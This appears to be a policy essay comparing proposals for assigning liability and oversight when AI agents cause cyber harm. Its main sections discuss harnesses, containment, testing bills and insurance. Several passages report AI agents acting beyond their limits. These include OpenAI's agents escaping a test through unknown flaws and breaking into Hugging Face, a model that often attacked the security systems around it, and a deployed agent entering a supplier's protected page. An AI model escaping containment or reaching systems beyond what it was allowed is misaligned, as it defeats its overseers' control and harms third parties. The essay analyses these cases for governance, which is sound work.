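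A legal standard would also have to separate dangerous flaws from harmless ones. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that some security teams now complain of "vulnerability slop", meaning pressure to fix AI-found flaws that hardly matter (Martin, 2026, in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*). If software makers had to pay for every unfixed flaw, they would spend money on the ones that lawyers could count, whether or not they were dangerous. It would be better to hold makers liable for flaws that attackers use to cause harm, or for well-known kinds of mistake.

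AI also blurs the line between a software maker and a model's developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns that people with little programming skill now have models write whole programs, and that this code is entering company systems. Suppose an administrator asks a model for a page where patients can look up appointments, and the page contains an SQL injection flaw. She publishes the page but cannot recognise the flaw. The argument that makers of insecure code should be liable for it would, in her case, apply to the company that trained the model.

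Holding software makers liable would add a responsible party without relieving the developer of responsibility. It would not help in case A, where the maker had published a patch six weeks before the attack. In case B, the supplier's login page did have a flaw, and whoever wrote the page may be liable to the supplier, but the flaw did not give the wholesaler's agent permission to enter the system.

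### Operators and basic security

Operators control which machines are exposed to the internet, who has a password and when patches are installed. In September, government and industry leaders said that simple attacks were still far more consequential than anything AI was doing (Geller, 2026, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise argued that familiar security measures could largely control the threat.

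Actual attacks give this case some support. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, observe that the AI campaigns seen so far used unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Fixing these weaknesses also protects operators from attackers who don't use AI, which safeguards on a model can't do.

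Their conclusion was already a little too strong, and later tests have weakened it further. Joyce told Congress in June that criminals had used an AI model to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google and the maker released a patch first. Until then, operators had no patch to install. In the UK AI Security Institute's latest test, GPT-6.2 Astra reliably took over a hardened network, starting from a foothold inside it. Good basic security still stops many attacks and limits the damage from others, but it offers less assurance than it did when breaking into a well-run network required a rare human expert.

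Small hospitals are the hardest case for holding operators responsible. A hospital's only IT worker may know that the records server needs a patch and that an old scanner should sit on a separate network, but he also has to keep both running. A fine for poor security would take money that might have paid for a second worker. The argument is therefore strong for a national bank but much weaker for a rural hospital, even if both run the same software. Some duties are still fair for both, such as changing a default password, which takes almost no time or money.

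### Release and deployment

An organisation that deploys an agent also decides what the agent can reach. The wholesaler in case B could have limited its agent to a list of public websites and blocked it from sending anything except ordinary page requests. Neither step requires knowing how the model works.

Woodward and Rogoyski think policymakers have neglected such decisions. They argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. Their main example is the Hugging Face break-in. They write that describing OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue" draws attention away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and the company had not reliably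 enforced any limits.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, reach a similar conclusion from measurements. They study the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In one experiment, they used a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to search a test program with nine planted weaknesses. With hand-built components, such as a collection of ready-made exploits, the system found all nine. Without them, the model caused no crashes that would prove a weakness and identified the right line of code for two of the nine. They also cite a benchmark on which the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on its harness.

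Riegler and colleagues infer that restricting a model is necessary but not enough. They would give the duty to assess a system's hacking ability to the party that controls the system, influences its behavior and can predict its actions. In their experiments this was the harness builder, a role the European Union's AI Act does not clearly name. The idea would help in case B if the wholesaler had bought its agent from a small company that combined someone else's model with its own tools. The model's developer would not know about those tools, and the wholesaler would not understand them.

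Google's experience supports the point about harnesses. Joyce testified that attackers had surrounded less capable models with purpose-built software and used them to find flaws. A rule that covers only the few most capable models will not apply to these systems.

Still, a small model's dependence on its harness is weak evidence of how much a frontier model does by itself. Happe and colleagues found that newer models made the existing hacking tool cochise far more successful, and most of that improvement presumably came from the companies that trained the models. The harness matters too, but the model contributes more, and its developer usually knows more about it than others do.

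### Limits of the deployment argument

Case C is a serious difficulty for the argument that attention should move from release to deployment. The deployer in that case is a criminal who downloads the model, retrains it and ignores every rule about containment. The developer that published the weights was the last law-abiding party with any control. Releasing an open-weight model cannot be undone, so rules about deployment can't replace scrutiny at release.

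Woodward and Rogoyski also call containment a discipline that any organisation can practise on its own computers. That is true of simple limits like the wholesaler's list of websites, but less true of a capable model that someone has told to hack. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so how strong a sandbox must be depends on how capable the model inside it is. A deployer can't judge that without test results, which usually come from the developer.

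The model's tendencies also affect cyber risk. In OpenAI's later test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often had. Only the developer could make that change, because it was in the model rather than in the security around it. Some developers instead leave it to their customers to limit the model's behavior. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, warns users that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to set explicit limits. The warning is useful to a careful deployer but does nothing for a third party whose server the agent enters.

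The deployment argument places more responsibility on a developer that deploys its own model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI meets every part of the test proposed by Riegler and colleagues because it had control, shaped the agents' behaviour and had reason to foresee an escape. A rule about release would not have covered OpenAI's experimental model. Two papers that criticise the focus on release therefore provide one of the better arguments for supervising what developers do before release.

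### The August letter on collective defence

On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The OpenAI-led effort grew to nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, divides the work among four groups.

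| Group | What the signatories want it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make defence an urgent priority for its leaders; fix the most dangerous weaknesses; protect systems that it cannot patch in other ways |
| Security firms and technology partners | Help operators install AI defences, and check that the fixes work |
| Governments | Share intelligence; pay for essential services that lack staff or money; widen access to defensive AI; "impose costs on attackers" |
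| Frontier AI companies | Provide access to models, significant funding and training; make agents traceable; report flaws privately |

The signatories addressed developers too. Their list of weaknesses is fair and covers old bugs, excessive permissions, weak passwords and unpatched software, all of which predate frontier models. They also recognised that security teams at essential services have long been underfunded. But they set no amounts, deadlines or penalties for anyone, and did not propose that developers pay for harm or delay a release while others catch up.

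The request to governments came in the same month that CISA ended its free assessments. Specialists at the research firm IANS noted that operators also still need trained people to turn AI tools into working defences (IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026)). A hospital with one IT worker could receive an excellent model for free and have nobody to check its findings.

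Martin reports in his companion piece that James Lyne, who runs the security-training organisation SANS, welcomed much of the letter but thought it lacked detail on how the work would happen and who would do it. Martin went further, accusing frontier AI companies of advancing their products quickly, creating serious problems and then pausing to write letters that ask governments and the security industry "to sort out the consequences of their actions".

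The criticism is partly unfair to the companies. Martin himself credits them with introducing Mythos-class models carefully, and he considers the evidence of damaging criminal use so far "incredibly thin". A week before his essay appeared, OpenAI committed $1 billion, about 40% of CISA's proposed annual budget, to help defenders of essential services around the world (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The commitment covers training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's own security products. If OpenAI counts that access at its normal prices, the commitment will cost it much less than $1 billion, and some recipients may later become paying customers. Even so, a water utility still benefits from a month of a technician's help.

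The money does not address Martin's main objection, which concerns agents. He thinks defenders are handling malicious hackers surprisingly well, but he treats people losing control of their own agents as a separate danger. Outsiders can reasonably share the work of resisting criminals and foreign spies, since the developers did not create them. Martin finds it absurd that the public might have more to fear from models built by law-abiding companies than from hostile states. He asks the developers to describe in their next letter a realistic legal framework for holding someone accountable when an agent attacks.

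The signatories came closest to this when they said that developers should "ensure agentic identities are traceable and accountable". Traceability would help the supplier in case B, who could find out whose agent had copied its price list. But the supplier would still have to find someone legally obliged to pay the $40,000.

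## Proposals for dividing responsibility

The companies that signed the August letter did not settle who should pay when an AI agent harms a third party. Two of them, OpenAI and Microsoft, have since published fuller plans, and members of Congress have proposed several more. The plans can usefully be compared on who has which duties, who checks that those duties are met, what happens after a failure, and who compensates the victims. Most plans focus on duties and checks, while compensation comes up mainly in separate liability bills.

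### OpenAI: secure what you control

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from 21 October 2026, asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users. It also asks governments to get advanced AI to defenders quickly, during what it calls a "defender's window", and to deal with older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

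Control is a sensible basis for dividing duties, because a hospital can't monitor an AI developer's customers and a developer can't install the hospital's patches. But several parties often share control of the same event. What an agent does depends on how the developer trained it, which tools the deployer gave it and what the user asked for, so each of them can argue that someone else controlled the part that failed. Under this principle, the victim also has a duty. Hugging Face controlled the vulnerable servers that OpenAI's agents broke into, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give those vulnerabilities compared with OpenAI's failure to contain its own test.

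OpenAI mostly addressed who should do the checking in an earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common, with CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the most important requirements depended on things that do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. In its view, OpenAI had covered several years of development work in single sentences. The objection is weaker for hacking than for loss of control, because CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already run cyber tests. It is still a good reason not to expect qualified auditors to be ready as soon as a law passes.

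Much of the October plan suits OpenAI commercially. The company sells defensive AI to the operators that governments would help, and duties on deployers and users leave it with a smaller share of the responsibility. Complying with one national framework would also cost it less than complying with many state ones. But OpenAI also asks for binding duties on developers and stronger public evaluation before deployment, which would place a real burden on it. It also cited its own agents' escape as evidence that the industry needs stricter standards, less than a month before California sued it over that escape.

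### Microsoft: compulsory government testing

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, proposes a law requiring "frontier-defining" models to undergo government testing before release, replacing the current voluntary process. Developers would still test their own models, and qualified outsiders would assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

Microsoft would give other companies duties too:

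- Providers would identify customers who want frontier-scale computing power or special access to dangerous capabilities, find out who really controls the account and watch for serious misuse. Banks do something similar under "know your customer" rules.
- Every agent would have its own identity, an owner who answers for it and only the permissions its task needs. Software outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others can check.
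- The most consequential systems would have an external brake that can pause, isolate or stop them.

Microsoft wants Congress to create a range of powers in advance for responding to failures. Officials could start by asking for more information or monitoring and could eventually restrict a company's access to computing power. In June, an order for extra monitoring while CAISI examined the disputed bypass would have done much less damage than the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

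Microsoft also separates compulsory reports of serious incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. This partly addresses the concern that companies will avoid looking for problems for fear of lawsuits. However, it is hard to decide which events belong in which category. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an internal service without harming anyone outside the company, which a company could plausibly have called a near miss.

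Compulsory testing would fall mostly on the few companies with the most capable models. Microsoft competes with some of them and has invested billions in OpenAI, so its interest in the rule is mixed. It sells businesses the kind of identity and permission controls it wants every agent to have. But it also runs one of the largest cloud businesses, which would have to check customers and might lose sales if officials restricted computing power. Microsoft is also one of the largest software makers, and its executive summary calls for faster repair of vulnerabilities without proposing that makers pay for the harm caused by flaws in their products.

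### Bills and drafts in Congress

Two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), who is behind the CLAIM Act, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also extend the 2015 information-sharing law, which Gold Eagle relies on, through fiscal year 2035 (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

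*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the two sponsors then took the oversight provisions out of the larger draft and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by an under secretary of commerce. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports.

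The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust the compute threshold by rule, which is quicker than going back to Congress. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add requirements for containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule would cover the months when a developer uses a model only internally, a period that Trump's order barely addresses.

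The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up a federal testing programme in the Energy Department. A developer that deployed an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the programme to deploy such a model, but the model would not have to pass. Congress or an agency would therefore need some other power to stop a model that did badly.

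Other senators were discussing such a power in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Demanding proof before anyone is hurt would shift the burden of gathering evidence from victims to the developer, which has that evidence.

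Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on 7 October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The principles are not a bill, but Cantwell is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

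The newest House proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with outside reviewers checking their work. Officials could impose civil penalties for violations and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

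AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The public seems to want Congress to pass something. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, though that figure doesn't show which guardrails they want.

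### Rules borrowed from other industries

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, uses nuclear plants, disease laboratories and weapons factories as precedents. Its main criticism is that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

Under this plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. Nuclear facilities and biological laboratories already have such scales, with required safeguards for each level. The AI version would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test the levels against real incidents. Unlike the NSA's secret threshold, a published scale would let a company see in advance what it had to do.

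Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies with the most advanced models and have full access to the models and the buildings. The government already does this at large banks, and the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. Examiners would see much more of a case like the Hugging Face break-in than a tester who receives a finished model would. They could have seen the message board in May and asked why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

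Examiners of AI developers would need the power to stop a test as well as the ability to identify problems. Federal Reserve examiners identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. AI examiners would also need enough technical skill to be confident when the developer's engineers disagree with them. People with that skill would be hard to find, as CISA's hiring troubles suggest.

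Two other security regimes show how rules can work without an examiner stationed at each company. Power companies must follow cybersecurity standards that an industry-funded body writes and federal regulators approve, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. Card networks require shops, by contract, to follow security rules, and a shop that ignores them can lose the ability to take cards. Large cloud companies could similarly refuse to host AI agents that lack an owner or activity records.

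These regimes work best against known mistakes, such as sharing an administrator's password. They also encourage companies to treat certification as the goal. In September 2013, assessors certified that the retailer Target met the card industry's standard, and within weeks thieves were stealing tens of millions of its customers' card numbers. A checklist for AI containment would become outdated even faster, since OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

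### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Another idea is to designate AI as the 17th sector of critical infrastructure. This would give AI companies a lead agency, a recognised place in the government's planning and easier access to threat intelligence. The designation could also make clear that large developers must report attacks on their own systems once CISA's incident-reporting rule takes effect.

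Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would be a smaller change than it sounds, because information technology is already one of the 16 sectors and many AI developers arguably belong to it. In his June memorandum on national security, Trump already told agencies to help willing developers protect their models. The designation would not by itself set any security standard or fund any staff.

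It also treats AI mainly as something to protect. This approach suits the theft of a model's weights, because the developer is the victim and the government has useful intelligence about the thieves, but it is a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in, where the danger came from the developer's own agents. Congress would have to add a requirement that developers report what their agents do to other people, which CISA's rule does not cover.

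### The proposals compared

The table includes two liability proposals alongside the plans for testing and oversight. "Existing law" means that a plan's main provisions give victims no new way to claim compensation.

| Proposal and its form in December 2026 | Main duty | Who checks | After a failure | Who pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October blueprint; company proposal | Each party secures the systems it controls | Public evaluators and independent assessors | Stronger incident response | Existing law |
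| Microsoft's plan; company proposal | Developers submit frontier models for testing; providers check customers; deployers limit agents | Government testers and outside assessors | Incident reports; restrictions that tighten in steps | Existing law |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*; unsigned paper | Safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | Penalties, mainly for military AI | Defence contractors that hid or recklessly ignored risks |
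| FRONTIER Act; House bill introduced in July | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Licensed verifiers and a Commerce official | Reports to Commerce and to states that ask | Existing law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill; introduced in September 2025 | Join a testing programme before deployment | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part | Existing law |
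| SAFE AI Act; House outline | Follow a safety framework; report incidents | Outside reviewers and the government | Civil penalties; emergency powers | Existing law |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Use reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | Courts | Criminal and civil liability | Careless developers, and some people who run agents |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act; House draft | Avoid causing harm | Courts | Damages | Developers, even careful ones |

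Congress could combine a testing proposal with a liability proposal, and Trahan sponsors one of each. Penalties go to the government, so a law could punish a developer heavily without compensating a hospital for its losses.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Congress can write a federal AI law as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which stops them from doing so (pre-emption). The choice has held up federal AI legislation for years, and it matters for cyber risk because a ceiling could displace California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

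The libertarian Cato Institute makes its case for a ceiling in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), which warns that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A developer trains one model for the whole country. If one state required it to publish details of a safeguard and another required it to keep them secret, the developer could not obey both. Even rules that don't conflict can require a company to write several reports about the same incident while its security staff are trying to contain it.

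Supporters of a federal floor worry that Congress will trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to add requirements. The position also has Republican support. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

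The patchwork argument may become stronger than it is today. The California and New York laws are similar enough that a large developer can comply with both at modest cost. If 20 states each required a different test before release, the cost could be serious. Congress could prevent that by overriding only state rules on testing before release, once a federal agency runs its own tests.

The three-year limit on the Great American AI Act's ban on state rules is a compromise, since states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again. But three years is a long time in AI. Less than eight months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the UK's hardest cyber range. If the federal rules took two years to write, developers could spend most of the three years under neither state nor federal rules. The ban would be easier to defend if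 it took effect at the same time as the federal rules.

A victim such as a hospital would lose little compensation if a federal ceiling displaced only the state safety laws, which give victims no right to sue, but a great deal if it also barred negligence suits. A ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" seems to leave general negligence law in place, because that law applies to everyone. Developers could still argue that a suit over how they train or test a model in effect regulates its development. A court would have to decide that question in a case like California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on general state laws. A sentence in the federal law preserving such suits would avoid years of argument.

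### When insurance can act as regulation

An insurer that expects to pay for a company's accidents has a reason to make the company more careful. It can inspect the company, charge more for bad practices or refuse to cover them. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, for example, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to use multifactor authentication.

Insurance can also help when companies are too small to pay for the harm they risk. In an invented example, a developer with $500 million in assets runs hacking tests that have a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage to other people. Better isolation would cost $5 million a year and reduce the chance to 0.4%. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $500 million, so isolation would lower its expected annual loss from $5 million to $2 million, saving it less than the isolation costs.

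Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure against the whole $2 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium would be $20 million with the present isolation and $8 million with better isolation. Spending $5 million on better isolation would cut the premium by $12 million, so the developer would isolate its tests properly even if it cared only about money.

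The result assumes that the law makes the developer liable, since otherwise the insurer has no risk to charge for. It also assumes that the insurer can tell good isolation from bad and has enough money to survive the loss. Insurers don't have decades of claims data for this risk, as they do for car insurance, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

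Cristian Trout thinks insurance has the most promise for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. He suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks rather than routine ones, in a way that encourages a specialised insurer, possibly one they own jointly. He would not accept an insurer owned by a single developer, because it would have little independence. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American plant operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others work.

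Insurance would work better after government testing began than as a replacement for it, because insurers could use the results to set prices. If insurance replaced testing, an insurer might accept a danger that victims could never prove in court, since it wants to avoid claims.

Victims can also buy insurance for their own losses. The supplier in case B might recover most of its $40,000 loss from a cyber policy without finding out whose agent copied the price list. But the supplier then pays, through its premiums, for a risk that other people create, and cyber policies don't cover every loss. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks.

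### The three test cases under the main proposals

In case A, Microsoft's plan deals most directly with the criminal who pretended to be a security tester. The developer would have to verify his identity before giving him access to dangerous capabilities, and ordinary accounts would keep stricter safeguards. OpenAI's principle would cover both the developer's failure to check and the hospital's six-week delay in patching. The FRONTIER Act would probably matter less, because it concentrates on catastrophic risk and this attack hit one hospital.

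Compensation in case A would depend on which liability proposal passed. The Hawley–Murphy bill is about hacking by AI agents, so it might not cover the injured patient, because a person used an exploit that the model wrote. The CLAIM Act would give her a claim against the developer even if the developer had been careful, but a court would still need a way to divide the damages between the developer and the hospital. Neither proposal would fund staff to install future patches at the hospital.

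In case B, Microsoft's rules for agents would help both before and after the break-in. If the wholesaler's agent had been allowed only to read public pages, software outside the model could have stopped it from getting past the login page. If that control failed, the supplier would be able to trace the agent to the wholesaler through its identity and records. OpenAI's principle is less decisive, because the wholesaler controlled the agent, the developer had trained it and the supplier controlled the page with the flaw. Testing before release might reveal that a model tends to break into systems, but testers could easily miss behaviour that appears once in a million tasks.

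The Hawley–Murphy bill would give the supplier its best argument against the developer, which should have known that its agent could hack. The bill would help less against the wholesaler, which might owe nothing if it had only been careless about what its agent could reach. To close that gap, Congress would have to impose a duty of reasonable care on deployers and specify that those who breach it are liable for the cost of investigating a break-in.

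Most of the plans would not work in Case C. American examiners can't work inside a foreign company without its consent, and a fine of $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets. The model might also fall below the compute threshold. Microsoft's customer checks apply to frontier-scale computing power, while the attacker needed only enough rented computers to run a finished model. A cloud company watching for serious misuse might notice him, but he could rent from one that doesn't monitor its customers for misuse.

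The remaining option is to prepare. Microsoft suggests using the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its spread to other models to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. The payroll company, for example, could store copies of its data where an intruder can't erase them. This would shorten a two-week failure to a day or two, whichever model the attacker used. The company can carry out this duty alone and at a reasonable cost.

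None of the plans works well for the small businesses that could not pay their staff. They had no control over the payroll company's security, and the people most to blame are out of reach. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed studying a federal insurance backstop, under which the government would cover part of the losses from a catastrophic cyberattack. Two weeks of missed wages at a few hundred small businesses would probably be too small a loss to trigger it.
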